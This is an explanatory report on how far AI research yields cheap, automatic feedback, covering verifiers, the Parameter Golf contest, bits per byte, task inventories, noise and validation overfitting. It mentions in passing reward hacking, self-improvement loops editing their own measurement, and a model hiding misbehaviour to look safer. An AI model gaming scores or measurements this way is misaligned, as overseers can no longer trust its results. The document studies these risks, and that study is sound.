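# Machine learning research as a field with cheap, automatic feedback

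## Why it matters whether AI research can be scored automatically

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Much of the research consists of changing something about how a model learns (its architecture, its training data, or the procedure that adjusts its parameters), training the model again, and checking whether the result improved. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the training program often prints the answer automatically as a single number. A small training run takes minutes to give an answer, whereas a trial of a new diet takes years.

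Several AI researchers argue that AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can score quickly and cheaply. If they are right, and AI research is such work, then AI systems can practise making better AI systems. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation is better at making the next improvement. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Clark also worries that small failure rates will compound. A safety technique that works 99.9 percent of the time would be down to about 95 percent after 50 generations and roughly 60 percent after 500. This assumes that nobody catches and repairs the errors along the way, which is pessimistic, but people have less time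 to catch them if the generations follow one another quickly.

### Verifiers, and why a poor guesser can do well

A verifier is a procedure that scores a proposed answer or design without human judgment, such as a program that checks a completed Sudoku grid or a software test suite. A verifier is sound if it does not pass bad work, and complete if it does not reject good work. Verifier coverage is the set of tasks for which there is a verifier that is reasonably sound and takes few resources to run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for procedures with a guarantee of soundness and uses "judge" for learned or prompted ones without it. Very few procedures in machine learning have such a guarantee, so the wider sense is more useful here.

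Checking is not always easier than solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where a finished grid is quick to check and slow to find, with multiplying two matrices, where checking offers no such shortcut. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which is harder to check. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. Most AI benchmarks rely on this kind of work, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, after which each check takes almost no effort.

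A verifier can make up for a great deal of weakness in whatever proposes the answers. A language model may have no reliable grasp of which actions undo which and still occasionally produce a working plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) builds on this observation with a general design in which the model proposes a plan, external critics check it, and the model uses their objections to propose another. Soundness, meaning that accepted plans are correct, comes entirely from the critics, but completeness still depends on the model eventually proposing a good plan.

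At the time, only about 12 percent of the plans from GPT-4, the best model tested, ran without error and reached the goal. Current models do far better, but the figure still illustrates the value of repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, 24 attempts would include at least one working plan about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.88²⁴), and a sound verifier would pick it out. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails on a problem once tends to fail on it again. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also notes that checking cannot recover a good answer that is missing from the candidates.

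When good proposals are rare, a verifier does much more harm by passing bad ones than by rejecting good ones. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is good. A verifier that wrongly rejects half of the good ones roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, which is annoying but tolerable. If it instead wrongly passes one in a hundred of the bad ones, about half of everything it passes is bad. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which language models write verifiers for other models' work. It reports that these verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which is mildly encouraging.

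A search for high scores will also tend to find any gaps in an unsound verifier. This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task's author did not intend and would not accept. Reward hacking becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows.

### A small training run as practice

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gives three conditions under which an AI system can practise a task. The environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Where a task fails these conditions, Karpathy expects progress to lag and to depend on imitating people or on skill that happens to carry over from other tasks.

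Parameter Golf, a public contest that OpenAI ran in March and April 2026, is a convenient test case. Entrants had to train the best language model they could in under ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, and the code and compressed model together could take up no more than 16 megabytes.

Such a run is almost perfectly resettable. The experimenter can delete the model and start the script again, and the failed run has no lasting effect. It is efficient, since one eight-processor machine could complete 144 ten-minute runs in a day, not counting scoring time. It is also rewardable, since an evaluation script measures how well the finished model predicts text it did not train on. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports more than 2,000 submissions in six weeks. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 in that time, where lower is better, although individual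 techniques rarely gained more than 1 percent. An agent, which is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next step, can work through experiments like these overnight, unsupervised.

Karpathy's test is passed by proxy runs, which are short or small training runs that researchers use to guess what a long or large one would show, though the guess can be wrong. The full training run of a leading commercial model does not pass, because it ties up thousands of processors for weeks or months, and nobody practises on it.

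### Validation loss and bits per byte

The Parameter Golf scores are in bits per byte. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Validation loss is the average of this loss over data held out from training. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5 percent, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

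Loss per token is a bad basis for comparing models that cut text into different tokens, because longer tokens are harder to guess and there are fewer of them. The usual remedy is to spread the loss over bytes, which belong to the text and not to the model:

**bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)**

Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. If a model's loss is 3.0 nats per token and the text averages 4.5 bytes per token, the loss is 3.0 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 4.33 bits per token, or 4.33 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.96 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) and many other papers use this formula, and researchers commonly describe the result as independent of the model's vocabulary.

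Bits per byte is not quite a fair way to compare models with different vocabularies. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tests it on untrained models, which should tie because they have learned nothing. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so its loss is about 10 bits per token with 1,024 possible tokens and 13 with 8,192. Parameter Golf entrants used vocabularies of both sizes, which averaged about 2.4 and 3.7 bytes per token. Dividing bits per token by bytes per token gives the two untrained models scores of about 4.2 and 3.5 bits per byte, where lower is better. The model with the larger vocabulary is therefore ahead by more than half a bit per byte before any training.

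Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at trained models that shared one network design, which another researcher had trained on the same documents cut into tokens in 85 different ways. Bits per byte was only weakly related to scores on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming. The strongest of the four correlations, −0.30, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, though the benchmark scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The finding applies only to changes of vocabulary. When the vocabulary and the test text stay the same, bytes per token is constant and bits per byte ranks models exactly as validation loss does, although a model with a lower loss may not be more useful.

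### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for concern is short.

1. AI systems become strong at tasks where feedback is cheap and sound.
2. AI research has feedback that is cheap and sound.
3. AI research is the ability that recursive self-improvement needs.
4. So a potentially dangerous ability lies inside verifier coverage, where AI systems can practise it and search for improvements automatically.

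Wei's "verifier's law", a strong form of premise 1, holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has now solved them. This is suggestive but subject to a selection effect, which Wei partly acknowledges by observing that benchmarks without easy verification struggle to become popular. Research on self-improvement is similarly skewed. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 65 of them (72 percent) work in domains with checkable answers. Failures on tasks that are harder to verify may therefore be going unrecorded.

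The argument's weakest point is probably the phrase "AI research", which may mean different things in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is most plausible if the phrase covers only work that ends in an automatic score, while premise 3 is most plausible if it covers all of the work, including research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and judging what the results show. If the meaning does shift, the conclusion does not follow.

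Clark replies that the field mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale again, and that ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, are rare. If so, AI systems could improve themselves through engineering and parameter-tuning alone, though more slowly than with original insight. Premise 3 would then depend only on the part of research that premise 2 already covers.

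Different steps of the argument need different evidence. Inventories of AI researchers' daily work test premise 2 by showing how much of that work yields a score, and measurement studies test whether the scores deserve trust. Demonstrations in which agents improve a fixed score bear on both premises 1 and 2. Controlled comparisons with human experts show how strong the systems have become on scorable tasks. Some of these comparisons express research taste as a compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute a baseline researcher needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the researcher being measured needs. Evidence for premise 3 comes from open-ended research graded by people and from observation inside AI companies, which can show whether automation speeds up the whole enterprise. Growth models take the premises as inputs and calculate whether the measurable part of research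 would be enough.

### Four questions to ask of a signal

"Cheap and sound" is too coarse for judging particular cases. It helps to ask four things about any automatic signal:

- What does it cost? A Parameter Golf run uses one and a third processor-hours of training.
- How long does it take? This is separate from cost, because money buys more runs side by side and does little to shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in order.
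- How noisy is it? Run-to-run noise is the spread in scores when someone repeats the same experiment with different random seeds. If a typical improvement is under 1 percent, a modest amount of noise can hide it or fake it.
- Does it measure what is wanted?

Wei's list of properties for a good signal combines two under "low noise": the score should vary little between repeated runs, and it should track the right thing. Problems with these call for different remedies. Repetition averages out random variation, though the extra runs take time and compute. If the score tracks the wrong thing, repetition only measures the wrong thing more precisely.

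Parameter Golf has examples of this too. One of the larger early gains, 0.032 bits per byte, came from changing the evaluation so that each token was predicted from more preceding text, without changing the model. The rules allowed this. Other scores were more suspect. Paudel and Sheshappanavar dropped 48 submissions with scores below 0.9, about 3 percent of all scored entries, from their analysis because they suspected that validation data had leaked into them.

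*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) points out that a self-improvement procedure has access only to a signal that stands in for its real target. The measurement therefore has to stay outside anything the procedure can modify, because otherwise the easiest way to improve the score may be to edit the measurement.

### A ranking of signals

Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that drive self-improvement in four tiers. The top tier is formal verifiers such as proof checkers, which are sound by construction. The second is execution feedback, which comes from running the code, the tests or the benchmark. They describe it as reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and they expect any fixed benchmark to be gamed eventually. The third is learned judges, which are models that score other models' output and are limited by their own competence. The bottom tier is a model's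 own signals, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Lower tiers are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks.

The survey's central observation is that systems have improved themselves more impressively the higher their feedback signal ranks. It describes this as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law", and the caution is warranted because nobody scored the 1,250 papers for strength of improvement. Individual experiments are consistent with the pattern. In *SpecForge* (2026), a coding agent's score dropped from 93.2 to 73.6 when a language model's opinion of the code replaced the results of running it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares a loop that trained on its own unverified output with two that had independent verification. The unverified loop finished at 0.538 accuracy on outside tests,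 about where it began, while the other two finished about 0.45 higher. All three remained perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so checking for that consistency would not have revealed the unverified loop's failure.

A high tier does not guarantee that training will succeed either. Chen, Wang and Qu cite training runs for code in which performance rose and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, even though the reward came from a real pass-or-fail check.

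Most automatic feedback in AI research belongs to the second tier. Training runs and benchmarks provide execution feedback, which ranks well above a model's self-assessment and well below proof. Choosing a research direction is harder to place in the ranking, and the survey splits it into two parts. The first, judging whether a proposed direction is sound, resembles verification, and researchers can at least build tests for it. The second, deciding which questions to consider or noticing that one is no longer worth answering, comes before any verification, because every tier of the ranking applies to a question that has already been chosen. A loop with a perfect signal could therefore keep improving its answer to a question that no longer matters.

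## Task inventories and interviews: which parts of AI research produce a score

An AI researcher's week may include writing code, watching a training run, investigating an odd result and deciding what to try next. To find out how much of this work produces a score and how much produces an argument, we first need a list of what AI researchers do.

### Epoch AI's inventory

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

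Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list for the leading AI companies. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and R&D stands for research and development. The list has more than sixty tasks, which its three authors drew from a literature review and brainstorming. They grouped the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
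- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs, evaluations, hardware and the serving of models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

They split a task whenever AI could plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They also split tasks more finely where the work calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that taste.

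Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI does. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person still does most of the work. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At 5, there is little or no human involvement.

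These ratings do not show whether a computer can score the result. AI may draft most of a status report even though no program can score its quality. People remain in charge of full-size training runs, while a computer reports the loss continuously. Epoch AI hopes forecasters can eventually track a measure such as the fraction of tasks automated, but a simple fraction would give a weekly memo the same weight as the decision about what to train next.

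### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about their daily work and how AI might change it. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on engineering, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about the pace. Two expected that within five years agents would turn a plain-language description into working code and run the experiment, which might cover half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound.

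The full report, Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), sorts research activities by how hard participants thought they would be to automate. They rated writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier, and high-level planning and analysing results as harder. Opinions were mixed on planning experiments in detail, making systems more efficient, and organising training across many machines.

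This order roughly matches how easily a computer can score the work, but the participants mostly gave other reasons for it. They cited ease of checking for debugging, repetition for monitoring, and the need for deep reasoning in new situations for planning and analysis. The match is therefore only weak evidence that easy scoring leads to automation, since work that is easy to score may also be more routine.

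AI has since improved at engineering faster than most of the eight participants expected. Six doubted that AI would soon manage two sample tasks, one of which was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version and test the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two most optimistic participants had forecast something like this for 2029.

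The predicted order has held so far. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced for researchers into Epoch AI's categories. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text.

That fraction is weaker evidence than it looks. A decision takes far fewer words than a program, so planning would make up little of the text even if agents did all the planning. Owen's participants said planning was crucial but quick compared with engineering. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide what to scale is more direct evidence, although a company has reasons to stress human control.

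### What feedback each activity gives

Some research engineering tasks are easy to score. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, presents seven such tasks. One is to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a graphics processor. Another is to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones.

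Owen's participants suggested tests for most research activities, but some of these tests change the task. For high-level planning, they proposed open-ended work to improve a key metric in a large project. This would be a demanding test, but it leaves out choosing the metric, which is a large part of planning. Nobody proposed a concrete test for organising training across many machines, though two participants stressed its importance.

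Even engineering can lack a clear signal. One of Owen's participants described bugs that are harder to notice than a crash because the code raises no error and returns wrong results. Another asked what to conclude when an agent tries a method from a paper and reports failure. The method may be bad, or the agent may have made a mistake. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence against an idea than a good score is in its favour. If an experiment takes ten minutes, someone can have the method implemented again from scratch, but if it takes a month, a good idea may be abandoned.

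Monitoring a large training run produces constant readings, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as relying on heuristics and improvised interventions. The readings show that something is wrong but not which remedy is best, and nobody reruns a month of training to compare remedies.

Reward design is part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A rising reward shows that the model is getting better at earning it, but is little evidence that the reward was well chosen. *Auriel's RL Pet Peeves* recommends checking whether the model reached the right answer by a shortcut that the scoring rubric missed.

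Research directions have no obvious score. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations as a proxy for research taste, but its creators suspect that the proxy is flawed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) instead judge AI-written research plans by the standards they apply to their colleagues, which takes more work than running a typical benchmark.

The table applies the four questions about signals to ten activities. Entries in italics come from the source in the last column. The others are inferences from how the work is done, and the costs and times are rough. Hyperparameters are settings a researcher fixes before training, and an optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

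| Activity | Automatic signal | Cost | Wait | Noise | Does it measure what is wanted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed | *Running time*, plus a check on the output | Very low | Seconds to minutes | Low | Mostly, if the test inputs resemble real ones | METR |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Validation loss in proxy runs | Low | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Partly; the best settings can change with model size | None |
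| Optimiser design | Validation loss after a fixed amount of computing | Low to moderate | Minutes to days | High beside typical gains | Partly; the rival optimiser may have been badly tuned | None |
| Data selection | *Accuracy of a model trained on the data* | Moderate | Hours to days | Moderate | Only for abilities the tests cover | Owen |
| Reward design | Reward during training, then separate tests | Moderate to high | Hours to days | High | *Poorly, if the model finds a shortcut* | Auriel |
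| Monitoring large runs | Loss and hardware readings | Very low | Seconds | Moderate | Shows trouble but not the remedy; *people rely on heuristics* | Chan and colleagues |
| Interpreting results | *A scaling law fitted to existing data*; often nothing | Low | Minutes | Moderate | Only where the question has a numerical answer | Owen |
| Evaluation design | Agreement with older tests | Moderate | Days | High | Poorly; a new test matters most where older ones are wrong | None |
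| Choosing what to scale | Result of the full-size run | Very high | Weeks to months | Unknown, as few repeat the run | Yes for the option chosen, but not for those rejected | None |
| Choosing research directions | *Speed of citation* | Low | Years | High | *Doubtful* | *TastyBench* |

Work on kernels, hyperparameters, optimisers and training data makes up a substantial part of AI research and comes close to having the feedback that the argument for concern depends on, although small runs are an imperfect guide to large ones. Tools for tuning hyperparameters automatically predate today's language models. Designing evaluations, choosing what to scale and choosing a research direction do not have such feedback.

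Tuning is only as useful as the evaluation behind it, which is a particular problem for safety research. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. For instance, a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer than one that does not.

### Disagreement at the CSET workshop

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off. They often talked past each other because they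 had different pictures of how automation works:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research. A productivity gain of perhaps 20 percent becomes tenfold and then far more, and faster progress soon clears the remaining bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next.
- **Amdahl's law.** Tasks that AI cannot do hold back the whole.
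- **Expanding pie.** Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the speed-up of the whole is:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Some of Owen's participants thought capable engineering agents might automate roughly half of researchers' hours. If AI made that half ten times as fast, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the whole would go only twice as fast. People who expect an explosion would reply that AI will soon speed up the other half too. The calculation also assumes that researchers keep doing the same work, but faster engineering may lead them to run many more experiments.

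Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side could see a sign of limited general intelligence and the other a fault in the software tools around the model. A growing share of automated tasks looks like acceleration to people who expect fast progress, but their opponents can answer that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and assess, so automating them quickly only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. The two sides disagree about whether success on tasks a verifier can check carries over to other work.

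The workshop identified observations that would help, including how quickly AI moves up through four kinds of work: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two. They also warned that evidence of progress in those two may arrive only shortly before full automation, which makes this measure a poor early warning. In 2026, Chan and colleagues found that benchmarks still focused mainly on software engineering.

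Participants also wanted better measures of "messy" tasks, which have vague specifications, depend on a lot of context or have no clear test of success. Evaluations include few messy tasks because tidy ones are easier to score.

Other signs would have to come from inside AI companies. If researchers kept taking on new kinds of work that AI could not do, this would support the view that automation expands the work available to people. A company that replaced junior engineers with research scientists would probably be expecting to automate engineering first. The share of computing that goes to experiments designed by AI may be the most informative sign, because it would show how far a company trusts AI's research taste when there is no score to check it against. Companies release such information voluntarily and unevenly.

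### What the lists leave out

These findings come from a small number of people. Owen interviewed eight researchers, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, from the same year, interviewed five. Later work is not independent of Owen's study. Toner and colleagues use Owen's six areas of work, Chan and colleagues roughly follow the same stages, and Joe Kwon, one of Chan's co-authors, also helped write Epoch AI's inventory. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

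The inventory's authors assigned the ratings themselves and call them quite subjective. Epoch AI published the work as the authors' view, not necessarily its own. The inventory may also omit some tasks. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project that used interviews with 132 workers to list the tasks in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. A list built from reading and brainstorming probably has similar omissions, and informal work that nobody writes down is unlikely to produce a score.

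A list also separates tasks that depend on one another. OpenAI observes that capabilities advance when all the steps of research succeed together, and that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. Much of the difficulty of the second job is in the coordination, so an agent could do well on many of the separate tasks and still be unable to do the whole job.

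These inventories describe how people do research, and AI systems may do it differently. Epoch AI notes, for example, that AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos. They may also be able to replace some judgment with more experiments. A person with time for one experiment has to choose carefully among fifty ideas, but an agent could test all fifty overnight in ten-minute training runs. Choosing which idea to test then matters much less, at least until somebody has to decide what to train at full size.

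## Measurement studies: noise, repeated testing and small experiments

An agent that tests fifty ideas overnight still has to work out which of them helped. The score from a short run may be misleading because the run was lucky, a problem that extra runs can solve. Extra runs don't help if the score is misleading because the agent has tuned for too long against one validation set, or because the idea helps small models but not large ones.

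### Run-to-run noise

Two runs of the same training code rarely finish with the same score, because the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data are random. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss over five runs of a language model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens of text. The standard deviation was nearly as large when only the starting values or only the data order varied.

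Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, runs each one once, and none of them has any effect. The scores will scatter around the baseline by chance, and the best of them will look like an improvement. If the scatter follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N scores leads the baseline on average by:

**expected lead = σ × ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx**

Here φ is the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. The lead is about 1.5σ for 10 changes, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. With σ = 0.008, the best of 100 changes that have no effect would appear to lower the loss by about 0.02.

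Real searches include some changes that work. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation s. On average, a fraction s² ÷ (s² + σ²) of the winner's apparent gain is then real. If s equals σ, that is half of the gain, and if s is a third of σ, it is only a tenth. Picking the best single run is therefore a reasonable way to find improvements, but on average its apparent gain overstates the real one.

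To measure a gain properly, a researcher repeats both the old version and the new one. The usual standard allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and asks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of size d. The number of runs needed for each version (each "arm" of the comparison) is:

**runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent, the 0.84 from the 80 percent, and the factor of 2 from the noise in both arms. Detecting a gain as large as the noise takes 16 runs per arm. A gain twice as large takes 4 per arm, and a gain half as large takes 63.

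At Parameter Golf's ten minutes per run, 32 runs take a little over five hours on one machine, so an agent can finish them overnight. Larger models cost much more to test. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that training a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 processor-hours. That is about $640 at their prices, so 32 runs would cost about $20,000. At $10 million per run, 32 runs would cost $320 million, which nobody would pay to confirm one small gain.

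Researchers stop repeating runs well before that point. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) relies on single runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model because of their cost. To gauge the noise, the researchers repeated the last tenth of one run with three different sets of data. The average score on ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, although some individual benchmarks moved by more than a point. These figures probably understate the noise, because the three versions shared the first 90 percent of their training.

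Testing many candidate changes requires a stricter standard than testing one. With 100 worthless changes, a 5 percent test would wrongly pass two or three as improvements. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm near 5 percent raises the requirement from 16 runs per arm to about 38. It takes fewer runs to try every candidate once, then repeat only the most promising few and judge them on their new scores alone. All the new scores must count, because an agent that reruns an experiment until chance favours it will again accept worthless changes.

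*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a compromise for a team of agents that all build on one shared best version of the code, so a false improvement would spoil every later comparison. The team accepts a change at once if it beats the current best by more than 2σ and reruns smaller gains with a second seed. This helps, but perhaps not much. If the team knew the true score of its current best and counted any gain in the second run as confirmation, about a quarter of changes with no real effect would still pass, compared with half without the rerun.

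Many published results don't meet even this standard. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that many reported gains in its field are within one standard deviation of run-to-run noise, and many papers report only a single run. It recommends at least three runs. By the formula above, three runs per arm are enough to reliably detect only gains of about 2.3σ or more.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) shows how this could mislead an agent working on another model. Agents tried to improve a language model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the resulting models with three different seeds. Most standard deviations across seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9. In that case, the average coding score fell from 65.0 to 63.9 after the agent's work, but anyone who saw only the best of the three runs could easily have reported a gain.

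Errors can also build up over a long search. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) covers 16 runs of two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, that try to improve an agent by repeatedly revising and testing it. The methods tested each version once on each task in a set of command-line problems. The researchers then retested every version eight times per task. They found that the scores recorded during the search had risen while the agents' real ability had not, and that the methods had been choosing between versions at close to chance.

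That result is bad for automatic search, but how bad depends on the size of the gains relative to the noise. In Parameter Golf, the best score fell by 0.166 bits per byte over six weeks. A standard deviation of 0.008 in loss per token corresponds to roughly 0.003 to 0.005 bits per byte with the contest's vocabularies. If the contest's noise was similar, the total improvement was more than 30 times the standard deviation, so luck cannot explain it. But a single step of 0.001 could easily be luck, and confirming it would take over a hundred runs per arm.

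### Reusing one validation set

A long search for higher validation scores tends to find changes that help only on the validation examples, because any finite set of examples has quirks. New seeds do not fix this, because every run is still scored on the same examples.

If a program guesses at random on a validation set of 1,000 true-or-false questions, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 100 such programs would score about 54 percent. Reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50 percent and then taking a majority vote of all 100 would raise the score to about 60 percent, but the vote would still get only 50 percent of new questions right. Researchers who tune against the same scores for months can unintentionally produce a milder version of this effect.

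How bad can it get? A short argument gives a limit that depends on how briefly someone could describe the final result.

1. Take one model, chosen before anyone looks at the validation set. Let its loss on each example lie between 0 and 1, and let there be n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its true loss exceeds its validation loss by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
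2. Now suppose that b bits are enough to describe the search's final result to a reader who has the training data but has never seen the validation set. There are only 2^b such descriptions, so the search could have ended with at most 2^b different models.
3. The chance that any of these models is off by more than ε is at most 2^b × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

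**gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ**

The formula does not include the number of experiments, so the bound stays small if the final recipe is short, even after thousands of runs. With 50,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit description limits the gap to 2.7 percentage points. An agent might see 300 scores of four digits each, which could carry about 4,000 bits. If describing the result required all of those bits, the limit would be 17 points. With 5,000 examples, the limit is 8.5 points even for the 100-bit description.

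Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether research agents find recipes this short. They used eight datasets, including images, census records and text. Training runs took five to ten minutes on the tasks that needed graphics processors. An "explorer" agent tuned a model against a validation set for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent then summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A "reproducer" agent rebuilt the model from starter code, using only that summary and the training data.

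Given a 32-token summary of the explorer's strategy, the reproducer came within 5 percent of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new best. One language model departed from the default settings in about 30 ways, yet a 16-token summary was enough to match its performance, which fell sharply only at 8 tokens. Without a summary, the reproducer reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did contain useful information.

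Bertran and colleagues also tried replacing the score the explorer received after each experiment with a single bit, indicating only whether the result was better than the best so far. The explorer did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. This restriction gives a guarantee, because the explorer's final choice can depend on the validation set only through those bits. With at most 50 experiments and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh improvement, so under 24 bits can identify any one of them. On the five classification tasks, the guaranteed limits were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were no more than 1.9 points.

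The researchers then tried to make the method fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on fresh data. The method detected all 38 inflated scores, because reproducers working from 128-token summaries could not match any of them. The reproducers also failed to match 6 of the other 64 scores, which were false alarms.

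This is encouraging for automatic search, and it fits earlier evidence. Bertran and colleagues cite a study that built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Scores dropped on the new sets, but most improvements carried over. Bertran and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning contests that found little overfitting.

The evidence is weaker for small gains in language modelling. The bound requires losses between 0 and 1, but the loss on a token has no upper limit, so the guarantee does not cover bits per byte. The 5 percent tolerance is also wide, because a typical technique gains less than 1 percent, and a reproducer could lose several such gains and still count as a success. The argument also has a gap if the language model behind the agents saw the validation data during its own training, since that information would bypass the summary. The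 researchers think this is unlikely but do not rule it out.

### From small runs to larger ones

A real gain that holds up on fresh data can still disappear in a larger model. Checking for this takes a lot of compute because it requires training the large models that a proxy run is meant to make unnecessary. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did so for the choice of training data. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, which used about 820,000 processor-hours.

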